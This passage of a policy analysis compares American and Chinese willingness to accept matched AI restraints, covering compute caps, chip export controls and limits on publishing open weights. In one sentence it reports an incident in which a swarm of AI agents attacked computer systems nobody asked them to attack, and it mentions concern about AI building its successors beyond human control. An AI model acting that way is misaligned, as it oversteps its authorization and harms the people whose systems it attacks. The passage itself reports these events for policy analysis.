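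Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls the American endorsement of the New Delhi text noteworthy after the refusal in Paris. The change in wording probably explains the endorsement better than a new openness to restraint. The Paris signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start a global dialogue and a scientific panel under the UN's Global Digital Compact. The New Delhi text doesn't mention the UN and promises respect for "national sovereignty".

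None of these texts legally restrained anyone, and the result of counting signatures depends on which texts are included. Counting one main declaration from each summit, each government signed three. Adding the Bletchley testing statement and counting the three Seoul texts separately, the United States signed six and China three. Of the declarations since Trump returned to office, China signed two and the United States one.

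### Cheap promises, ambiguous refusals and mixed voices

Governments may sign a weak text as a step towards a strong one or as a way of avoiding it. Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, calls the two kinds of soft law iterative and substitutive, and lists four features that help to tell them apart while negotiators are still drafting:

- a sunset clause or a review
- a timetable leading to a binding instrument
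- specific responsibilities for identifiable actors
- some monitoring or reporting.

A text with none of these is almost certainly a substitute for binding rules, though even a text with all four may not lead to any. Floridi applies this test to the declarations from all four summits and judges them to be mainly substitutes.

That seems right for Paris and New Delhi, but perhaps a little harsh on the earlier summits. The United States and Britain announced AI safety institutes at Bletchley, and CSIS reports that Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced plans for their own by the time of the Seoul summit. Founding an institute takes staff and money, so it is better evidence of willingness than signing a declaration. Floridi also argues that powerful states have an incentive to keep AI governance fragmented. If Washington and Beijing sign vague declarations partly to put off firmer ones,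 their signatures could even be a sign of reluctance.

Refusals are just as ambiguous. In September 2024, nearly 100 countries took part in a summit in Seoul on military AI, which adopted a "Blueprint for Action" that China did not sign. The blueprint was not binding and so could not ban anything, although the headline of Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) suggests that Beijing had turned down a ban. The missing signature on a text about military AI also does not show that China objected to the passage on nuclear weapons. The American refusal in Paris is equally weak evidence of reluctance on safety testing or compute caps, because the Paris Statement required neither. It is useful to check whether the same government accepts the same idea in another forum or in different words.

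Current and former officials of one government can also appear to disagree. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing in September 2026 that the two countries should build up dialogue on AI. A day earlier, the foreign ministry had attacked Amodei's call for a slowdown as fearmongering. Cui no longer speaks for the government, so the ministry's statement is better evidence of China's official position. But the two statements are compatible, since Beijing could want talks with Washington and still reject Amodei's terms.

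Some American statements also contradict each other less than they seem to. In the speech that rejected global governance, Kratsios called regulatory and other policy frameworks necessary to earn the public's trust, and said that AI governance "must be local". A government with this view might require testing at home and still refuse to promise another state that it would. Its domestic law would then be evidence that it accepts the restraint, but not that it would accept a treaty containing it. When officials do disagree, the best guide is usually the official with authority over the issue, and then what the agencies do afterwards.

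### The rule for each issue

A comparison therefore needs the same three pieces of information about each government for each kind of restraint: its stated position, with the date and speaker; its conduct; and any known response to an offer of matching restraint. The response is the most informative because it is the only direct test of how much restraint the government would accept.

It is also the rarest, and some apparent examples don't qualify. Amodei runs a company and cannot make an offer on behalf of the United States. ABC News reports that his essay also called for keeping restrictions on China's purchases of advanced chips, so it didn't propose equal limits. Beijing's angry reply is therefore poor evidence of how it would respond to a matched slowdown. Bessent's proposed notification mechanism did come from a government, but it would require the two states to share information and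 wouldn't limit their AI.

Where no government has made a real offer, a state's conduct still shows that it will accept at least the restraint it already practises, but it might accept any amount more. We can be sure that one state is more reluctant only if the most it would accept is less than what the other already does or has credibly agreed to do. Otherwise the ranking is a judgement, and a new offer from either side could overturn it.

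## Limits on training compute

Neither government has publicly offered to cap its own developers' training compute if the other does the same. The evidence on whether they would accept a cap comes from laws that use compute thresholds for milder purposes, American controls on chips, and how both governments replied in September 2026 when the head of a leading American developer called for a slowdown. Much of this evidence applies only to some kinds of cap, so this section first explains what a cap would measure.

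### What a cap counts

A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before starting it. Training feeds a model text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Total training compute is therefore roughly

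C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only these active ones. A model with 10¹² active parameters, trained on 2 × 10¹³ tokens, takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

This run would be 120 times a ceiling of 10²⁴, 12 times a ceiling of 10²⁵, and 12% of a ceiling of 10²⁷. Advocates of caps have proposed limits across this range. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴, Tolga Bilge's draft treaty has an outer limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre argued for 10²⁷ in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. The table shows the largest model that fits under each ceiling at the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. It also applies the ceilings to six models with compute estimates, four American (gpt-oss-120b, GPT-4, GPT-5 and Grok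 4) and two Chinese (DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking).

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Largest model that fits | American models over the ceiling | Chinese models over the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 91 billion parameters | All four | Both |
| 10²⁵ | 290 billion | GPT-4, GPT-5, Grok 4 | Neither |
| 10²⁶ | 910 billion | Grok 4 | Neither |
| 10²⁷ | 2.9 trillion | None | Neither |

In this group, ceilings of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ restrict only American developers. A ceiling of 10²⁴ restricts everyone, although Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b are only slightly above it. The estimates are rough and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Frontier runs have probably grown since, so the ceilings that would restrict only American developers may now be higher.

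The strictness of a compute threshold depends on what the rule requires above it as well as on the number. Above 10²⁵, the European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify regulators and take on extra duties, but it lets them continue training. A ban at 10²⁵ would have stopped GPT-4. A government that accepts a reporting threshold has therefore not accepted a cap at any level. Scher and colleagues use both kinds of rule, with monitoring below the level of their ban.

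Governments could also limit the hardware. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, 100,000 of these chips would finish the run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 35 days. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. On 16 chips the same run would take almost 600 years, and a run of 10²⁴ would take about five. A run of 10²² would take only 18 days, so small groups could still reach the level where the proposed monitoring begins.

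A rule must also specify which uses of compute count toward the limit. Developers now put a good deal of compute into later stages of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, and into running the finished model for longer on each question. A cap on only the first stage of training would push developers to shift compute to these other uses.

### How far a cap would slow progress

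A fixed cap on training compute becomes less restrictive over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would match today's runs of 9 × 10²⁴ in two years and today's runs of 10²⁶ in about four. But researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to these improvements, so a cap might slow them too.

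To find out how much, Barnett listed 36 innovations that developers used in the main stage of training two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where the paper that introduced an innovation gave enough detail, he estimated how many operations its experiments took and how fast the hardware was. The experiments behind the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of the example run above. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations. Some of these were faster ways of doing a mathematically identical calculation, so nobody had to train a whole model to check them, though testing them could take many chips.

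Barnett found that capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100 chips. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Losing half of all innovations would still matter, and a simple count gives a small refinement the same weight as the transformer. Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and whatever closed laboratories have discovered in private, so the research may have needed more compute than he estimates. His figures err in the other direction too, because researchers under a cap would find ways to use less compute. Among innovations that used a measurable amount of compute, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues to 2028, the typical innovation will need about 10²⁴ operations,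 and a cap near that level could then slow research noticeably.

The finding is about better methods, and a cap would still stop the largest runs directly. But the finding makes a cap harder for governments to accept, for two reasons. A cap meant to hold for many years probably needs limits on research as well, which Scher and colleagues, including Barnett, add to their proposal. The leading state also has to worry that if methods keep improving while scale stands still, its lead will depend less on chips and more on ideas. Chinese developers, who have had to work with little compute for years, might do well under those conditions.

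### American thresholds and American chip controls

Biden's executive order of October 2023 made 10²⁶ operations the standard American threshold. A company training or planning to train a model above it had to tell the federal government, explain how it protected the weights and share the results of its safety tests. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data had a threshold of 10²³. The order allowed runs of any size. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report this information quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

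State laws still use this number. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and counts later rounds of training towards the total. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses the same threshold. Both laws require disclosure. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court. The federal government has dropped its own disclosure requirement, and no federal or state law limits the size of a training run.

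Washington has been much more willing to limit compute in China. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American export controls on AI technology grew partly out of compute governance, the idea that a government can steer AI by controlling the hardware it needs. The Commerce Department first restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia designed slower chips to stay just within them. In January 2025 Biden's administration extended licensing requirements to much of the world and, for the first time, to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May that it would rescind this extension. His administration also stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, allowed them again in July, and allowed sales of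 the more powerful H200 in December.

These export controls work somewhat like a compute cap on China alone, and they probably make Washington less willing to accept a matched cap. A matched cap would slow Chinese progress in exchange for slower American progress, and the controls already provide some of that Chinese slowdown without slowing the United States. In May 2026 Anthropic attributed the democracies' substantial lead in compute to American and allied innovation and to bipartisan export controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and benefits from the policy, but officials in both parties have reasoned in much the same way.

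The controls may achieve less than their supporters hope. Barnett expects the controls to do little to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because many innovations need little hardware. The controls can still limit the size of Chinese training runs and the number of customers that Chinese companies can serve.

### Chinese rules, draft laws and objections

None of the main national AI rules that China adopted from 2022 to 2025 has a compute threshold. They cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI services and labels on AI-generated content. The generative AI measures of 2023 apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt a company's internal research. A service needs a security assessment if it could sway public opinion or mobilise people, whatever the size of its model. A company could therefore train a model of any size without breaking these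 measures if it did not offer the model to the public. The measures also encourage companies to share computing resources.

Some Chinese proposals do include compute thresholds. In March 2024, a group led by scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law published a draft AI law that would place extra duties on "critical AI", a category that includes foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on) above a certain level of compute, parameters or use. The draft gives no figure and does not ban larger models. In 2023, a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had proposed a different system that would require developers to get a permit for any AI on a "negative list". In September 2024, a national standards committee on cybersecurity published an AI Safety Governance Framework that recommended registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacity passed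 a certain threshold, but it also gave no figure.

A compute threshold is a respectable idea in Beijing, and one official body has recommended using one for registration. Biden's order went roughly as far, but it set a specific number and had legal force. The Chinese recommendation doesn't show that China's leaders would forbid a large training run.

The small size of Chinese training runs is not evidence that China is willing to limit training compute, either. Chinese developers cannot buy enough chips, and their government has been trying to get them more.

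Chinese officials have often objected to the chip controls. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports a September 9 statement in which the commerce ministry, responding to American accusations of distillation by Chinese AI firms, accused the United States of seeking "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly". The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington punished the firms, but it also offered "constructive and professional discussions" on AI as equals. A government can reject a limit imposed by its rival and still accept one that binds both. Similarly, Washington can favour limits on China while refusing them for itself.

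### The slowdown call of September 2026

Three days later, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which could outpace people's ability to control them. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed with Amodei.

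In his essay, Amodei set out three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that "pacing does not mean halting", and the steps concern the speed of progress and ways of checking it. Reactions to the essay are therefore only indirect evidence of views on a compute ceiling. A government that rejects any slowdown would presumably reject a low ceiling too, but one that favoured slowing might prefer another method.

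The essay contained a second proposal that worked against the third step. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centers. The stated aim, quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), was to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Anyone in Beijing who read the whole essay would have found both an invitation to cooperate and a plan to leave China further behind.

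Trump answered first, on September 13, when a journalist at an Irish golf tournament asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation (Superville and Tang 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He said "we can put guardrails" but named none, and he blamed unidentified "negative forces" for warning of things he said would not happen.

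Other Republicans gave similar answers with more sympathy for safety measures. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" that would preserve the country's edge over China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that two days later he said a moratorium would give up that edge and companies could regulate themselves. Bessent thought laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but he too stressed staying ahead. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council, told the executives that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, called for action to slow development but offered no concrete steps. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation.

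Nobody asked Trump about a slowdown that China would match. His main objection was to losing the lead, and a limit that slowed both countries equally might leave the lead intact. But he also argued that winning would help to deal with the risks. A president who believes that has little reason to prefer mutual restraint to a race his country is winning, and a state that prefers the race has an acceptance level of zero.

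His conduct over the next two weeks fits this reading. On September 29 he and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that included independent audits and safeguards against AI systems gaining unauthorized access. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he also backed a rapid expansion of data centers despite opposition from local communities, and planned a ten-member board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord shows that the White House will accept some checks on AI companies, but its policy was to expand compute.

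On September 14, a Reuters journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry in one question about both the call to slow down and Amodei's warning that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security. The ministry's reply was more guarded than the headlines about Beijing hitting back suggest. According to the transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, Guo said in three sentences that AI matters for all humanity, that everyone should promote its "open and inclusive development", and that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would hamper global governance. He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown, and he did not mention chips. His emphasis on development suggests little enthusiasm for slowing, but he left Beijing free to take either position later.

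The commerce ministry may not have responded to the essay. Stan, citing the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the ministry called it further proof of America's pursuit of technological hegemony in AI. But these words closely match a ministry statement of September 9, which Xinhua published before the essay appeared. The Global Times or a later report probably presented that statement as a response to the essay. Without this reported response, no Chinese ministry is on record as rejecting Amodei's proposed slowdown.

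State media were harsher, and most of their criticism was about containment. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) describes an editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" targeting China. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by seeking China's cooperation while trying to restrict its chips, computing power and models. This objection is to the terms, and it would not apply to an equal slowdown without the chip controls.

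Another commentator, Ma Jihua, objected to slowing itself. He told Qi that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". His objection is closer to doubt about American sincerity than to a defence of racing, and a binding matching condition is meant to solve the problem he describes. Neither man speaks for the government, although a state newspaper printed their views.

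Chinese security officials have also shown some concern. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) notes that the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently urged faster work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks. It also quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who asks what cooperation on frontier safety would look like for Beijing while Washington restricts its access to frontier compute. China seems likely to raise the chip controls in any negotiation over a cap, so its two objections would be harder to separate there than in analysis.

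Two months later, Amodei (2026) outlined American legislation with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators a place inside the company. The law would also slow the advance of the most capable models and set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Legislators could define such a speed limit in terms of compute, but its purpose is to control how fast one generation of models produces the next.

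He also called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build it first. He still supported both coordinating with China on safety and "holding the line on export controls", and he welcomed White House steps towards an incident hotline with Beijing. So even the most prominent American advocate of slowing down was not offering China equal limits on compute.

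### Who pays under each kind of cap

Suppose the larger state has 100 units of computing capacity and the smaller has 10. Both might say they favour equal treatment but mean very different rules.

| Rule for both states | Larger state (100) gives up | Smaller state (10) gives up | Ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling of 10 | 90 | Nothing today | 1 to 1 |
| Equal cut of 20% | 20 | 2 | 10 to 1 |
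| Freeze at current levels | Future growth | Future growth | 10 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling of 100 | Future growth | Nothing until it has grown tenfold | 10 to 1, then falling as the smaller state grows |

Under an equal ceiling of 10, only the larger state has to cut immediately, and it loses its lead. The ceiling affects the smaller state only later, when it would otherwise have grown past 10. With an equal percentage cut, the larger state gives up ten times as many units but keeps its advantage, so the smaller state may like this option much less even though it gives up only 2. A freeze also preserves the gap, and the smaller state would have to accept its position for as long as the agreement lasted. The ceiling of 100 is a possible compromise because the larger state stops growing immediately and the smaller state may catch up if it can get the hardware.

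The real gap is about this size or a little larger. Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate puts the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data center at about 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Cutting Colossus 2 to Horinger's level would idle 93% of it. By contrast, if Colossus 2 starts at 100, a 20% cut at both sites would leave it at 80 and Horinger at 5.6. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the national American advantage at ten to one and growing. Epoch AI's figure compares single sites and the other is a commentator's summary, so their rough agreement doesn't establish a precise national ratio.

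The unit used to set a limit also matters. Epoch AI found that China has plenty of energy, but that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and that Huawei's best chips use more electricity for the same work. An equal limit in megawatts would therefore allow American data centers more computation than Chinese ones. This gives Beijing a reason to insist on a limit in operations, which would allow both the same amount.

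A ceiling on single training runs would also constrain the United States less than the table implies, because most proposals limit each run and not the country's total capacity. American companies could use the remaining chips to serve customers, run more experiments or train several models at once. The United States would lose its advantage in the size of its biggest models but keep its advantage in all other uses of chips. Hardware limits like those of Scher and colleagues would cover more activity, because they put large collections of chips under monitoring whatever their use.

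Both governments have reason to reject the other's preferred version. Scher and colleagues admit that their equal ceiling "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They also estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so Washington can't obtain the safety benefit alone. Amodei, by contrast, wanted pacing that would not sacrifice the American lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington will have to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. If Salib is right about Beijing and Trump means what he says about winning, Beijing will reject an equal cut and Washington won't accept an equal ceiling.

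### Verdict as of December 2026

The United States is probably less willing than China to accept an equal ceiling low enough to restrict frontier models. American developers would bear most of the immediate losses, and the president and the House speaker have publicly argued against slowing down. The chance that this judgement is right is perhaps two in three. The main reason for doubt is that no Chinese official has endorsed a ceiling of any size. China may also be unwilling to accept any ceiling, in which case neither state is holding the other back.

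China is more likely than the United States to block an equal percentage cut or a freeze, but this is a low-confidence judgment because it is based on China's interests rather than on statements by its officials. Trump's support for more data centers suggests that the United States would reject both as well. A reporting threshold is more likely to be accepted, since California and New York already have one and a Chinese standards committee has recommended something similar, but the current federal government has shown no wish to restore its own. No version of a cap on the size of training runs currently has the support of both countries.

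## Release of open-weight models

Although an equal ceiling on training compute would mainly restrict American developers, China has more to lose from an equal limit on publishing model weights, because the leading American companies already keep their best models closed. But Beijing has begun to register some releases and has drafted rules that could stop others, while Washington has no such rules and has urged American companies to publish more.

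### What a limit would require

The strictest rule would forbid developers to publish the weights of any model above a set level of ability, and its effect would depend on how regulators measured that level. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed UK AISI and CAISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. A ban on publishing any model that had ever completed the attack would have kept K3's weights private, but a ban covering only models that succeeded at least half the time would have let Moonshot publish them.

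A milder rule would let developers publish a model after testing it. The tests have to account for what users can do to an open model, including retraining it to remove its safeguards. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The copy did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and in biology it was at most slightly ahead of other open models. OpenAI counted both results in favour of release.

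Developers who judge a new model's risk by comparing it with existing open models could become less restrained over time. Each release raises the capability of the models anyone can download, so the next release seems to add less danger. If developers in both countries reason this way, they can gradually come to publish models that none of them would have published at the start.

Governments could also require a waiting period between selling access to a model and publishing its weights. Moonshot planned to wait 11 days with Kimi K3. A six-month wait would have moved publication to mid-January 2027, and software companies could have used the closed version in the meantime to find and fix weaknesses in their products. The best open models now trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a six-month wait would put them about ten months behind if nothing else changed.

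Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because anyone may have copied the files and can run them on private machines, where the developer can't monitor their use. A developer that only sells access can close an abuser's account, correct a fault or withdraw the model. Sam Altman cited this irreversibility when he postponed OpenAI's open release in July 2025, saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

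Publication is also hard to hide, because developers want other people to find the files. A rival's officials can download a model within minutes of its release and see who published it. This makes a ban on publishing one of the easier restraints to check, although detection comes too late to undo a breach. A state could also blame a breach on a leak. In early 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta gave them to selected researchers. A testing requirement would be harder to check, because the published files don't show which tests the developer ran.

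### American policy since 2024

Biden's 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to study open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its findings in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA assessed how much risk open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and act if the risk grew, possibly by restricting access to some models. Biden's officials might therefore have accepted a limit in response to a demonstrated danger, whatever China did, but they left office without setting one.

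The US export rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since there was little point in restricting them when anyone could download a more capable model.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 replaced this tolerance with support. The White House argued that open models free startups from dependence on a single supplier, let businesses with sensitive data run AI on their own machines, and could become global standards. The plan let each developer decide whether to release its models openly. It also directed the NTIA, which had considered restrictions a year earlier, to encourage small businesses to adopt open models.

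On September 15, 2026, Bessent told Congress that the country needed more open-source models to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). In the same testimony, he cited Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, as a step towards artificial general intelligence. His call for more open models does not imply that he wants the weights of Mythos published. American companies have mostly released the weights of models well below their best. OpenAI, for example, used well over ten times as much compute to train GPT-5 as to train gpt-oss-120b. Washington could keep promoting the release of models like gpt-oss-120b and still agree to a ban that covered only the most capable models.

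A U.S. federal ban on releasing open-weight models would face a legal obstacle that a Chinese ban would not. In the 1990s, federal judges treated source code as speech under the Constitution in a case that the mathematician Daniel Bernstein brought over encryption software. Courts have not settled whether model weights are also speech, and a developer that wanted to publish them would very likely sue.

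### Chinese policy and the October 2026 draft

Chinese plans favoured open source before today's language models existed. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces the official phrase "open source and openness" to the 2017 national AI plan. In August 2025 the State Council's "AI Plus" policy encouraged universities to count open-source work towards students' credits and staff evaluations. Xi used the phrase again at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, and some observers concluded that China would keep publishing weights whatever the risk.

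Webster thinks these observers read too much into one line. It came from the first of Xi's four points, and the second called for risk awareness, security and controllability. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards bodies wrote under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance in September 2025, had already warned that flaws in an open base model spread to products built on it, and that criminals can more easily turn open models to malicious ends. The framework is guidance and does not prohibit any release.

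By mid-2026, Chinese officials were considering firmer measures. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they discussed new export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, partly because of concern about American models such as Mythos. *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that policy analysts thought the rules might soon change as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and similar models approached the frontier.

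On October 16, the ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The announcement, in 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), invited comments until November 15. It also required companies, effective immediately, to register before exporting any of the listed technologies.

Companies may not export a prohibited technology at all, and they need a licence to export a restricted one. The draft would, for example, prohibit exports of technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code and restrict exports of AI-assisted tools for finding software vulnerabilities, according to the commerce ministry's spokesperson in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). It would also restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to the business news site Caixin (财新网) in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术*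 (2026). That threshold is about twice the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2.

玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an explainer from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reports that the draft would also prohibit exporting models of any size trained on what the state classes as core data. It would restrict exports of models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class.

The draft is lenient towards open release. It excludes technology that is already public, and new open releases qualify for automatic licences, which should be granted almost immediately on application. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft also excludes access through websites, apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software query a model on the developer's servers. But a company that installed a restricted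 model on a foreign customer's own servers could need an ordinary licence. Beijing would make it easier to publish such a model openly than to supply it to one foreign customer. A government worried mainly about misuse would probably do the reverse, so the draft looks more like an attempt to control private transfers of technology while keeping the benefits of openness.

Officials would still gain a power they could use later. Automatic licences can apply only to restricted technologies, so a company presumably couldn't publish a model that officials had classed as prohibited. The ministry has not explained whether a general-purpose model that can also write malicious code would be prohibited. Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the outflow of models, though it isn't doing so now.

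Two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, soon went through the new process. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) reported on October 23 that both had won state approval for global use of their models. But the explainer from 玉渊谭天, the account that broke the news, reports that the two companies had completed registration, released their models openly and licensed them for use abroad. This description fits the announcement better, and it is weaker because approval implies that the state could have refused, whereas registration lets the state know what is leaving the country.

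The explainer also contrasts the Chinese draft with the American export rule of January 2025, which treated destinations differently according to their sensitivity. The Chinese draft would also treat countries differently, giving members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025, extra help with some exports. The commerce ministry said that China wants to work with other countries, as equals, on the risks of AI spreading and escaping control. The ministry was inviting discussion of the problem that open weights create, but it did not offer to match a limit.

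### Limits on using the rival's models

Most of Washington's recent proposals about open weights concern Chinese models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use them, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the companies like these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and effective. The chairmen called their use a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

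This proposal would not limit open release. Moonshot could still publish its weights, and criminals could still download them. If China responded with a matching ban on American models, developers in both countries could keep publishing. The table shows that little of what either government does limits the release of its own country's models.

| Measure | Status | Whom it limits | Limit on the state's own open releases |
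|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule on closed weights, January 2025 | Rescission announced in May 2025 | American developers | None, because it exempted published weights |
| US sanctions on Chinese model makers, July 2026 | Threat | Chinese developers | None |
| House chairmen's proposal, November 2026 | Recommendation | American users of Chinese models | None |
| China's export catalogue, October 2026 | Draft, with registration in force | Chinese developers | Registration, automatic licences and possibly some bans |

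Bessent made the sanctions threat, as SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported. He has also accused Chinese firms of building their models by distillation, which means training on another model's answers. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but American developers forbid competitors to distil theirs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Beijing rejects such charges. DeepSeek wrote in 2025 that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's output, although the web pages it used contained some.

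Anthropic's figures measure how much its competitors queried its models, but not how much of the Chinese models' ability came from the answers. If that share is large, keeping weights closed protects American companies less than it seems to. A Chinese developer would gain some of a closed model's ability from its answers, and could then give it to everyone by publishing weights. A limit on Chinese open releases would slow that spread, which gives Washington a reason to want a matched deal.

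The additional American open models that Bessent calls for would do nothing to prevent copying. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times, points out in *历史性反转* (胡, 2026) that anyone, including Chinese companies, can use an open model. He adds that promoting open models would weaken the business of America's closed developers, which depend on charging for access. Hu is a critic of Washington, but both points seem correct.

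### What each country would give up

Chinese developers gain a good deal from releasing their models' weights. Webster lists users around the world, goodwill, possible business for Chinese cloud companies, and attention that helps startups find investors and staff. Chip shortages give developers another reason to release weights, because a company that can't serve all its customers while training its next model can let them run the current one on their own machines. Cheap open models also put pressure on the prices that American companies charge, which may appeal to a Chinese government angry about chip controls.

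| Rule for both states | Leading American developers | Leading Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Register releases with the government | Paperwork for occasional open models | Already required for listed technologies |
| Test before publishing weights | An extra step for occasional open models | An extra step for their main models |
| Wait six months before publishing | Almost no effect on their best models | Half a year's lost adoption for each model |
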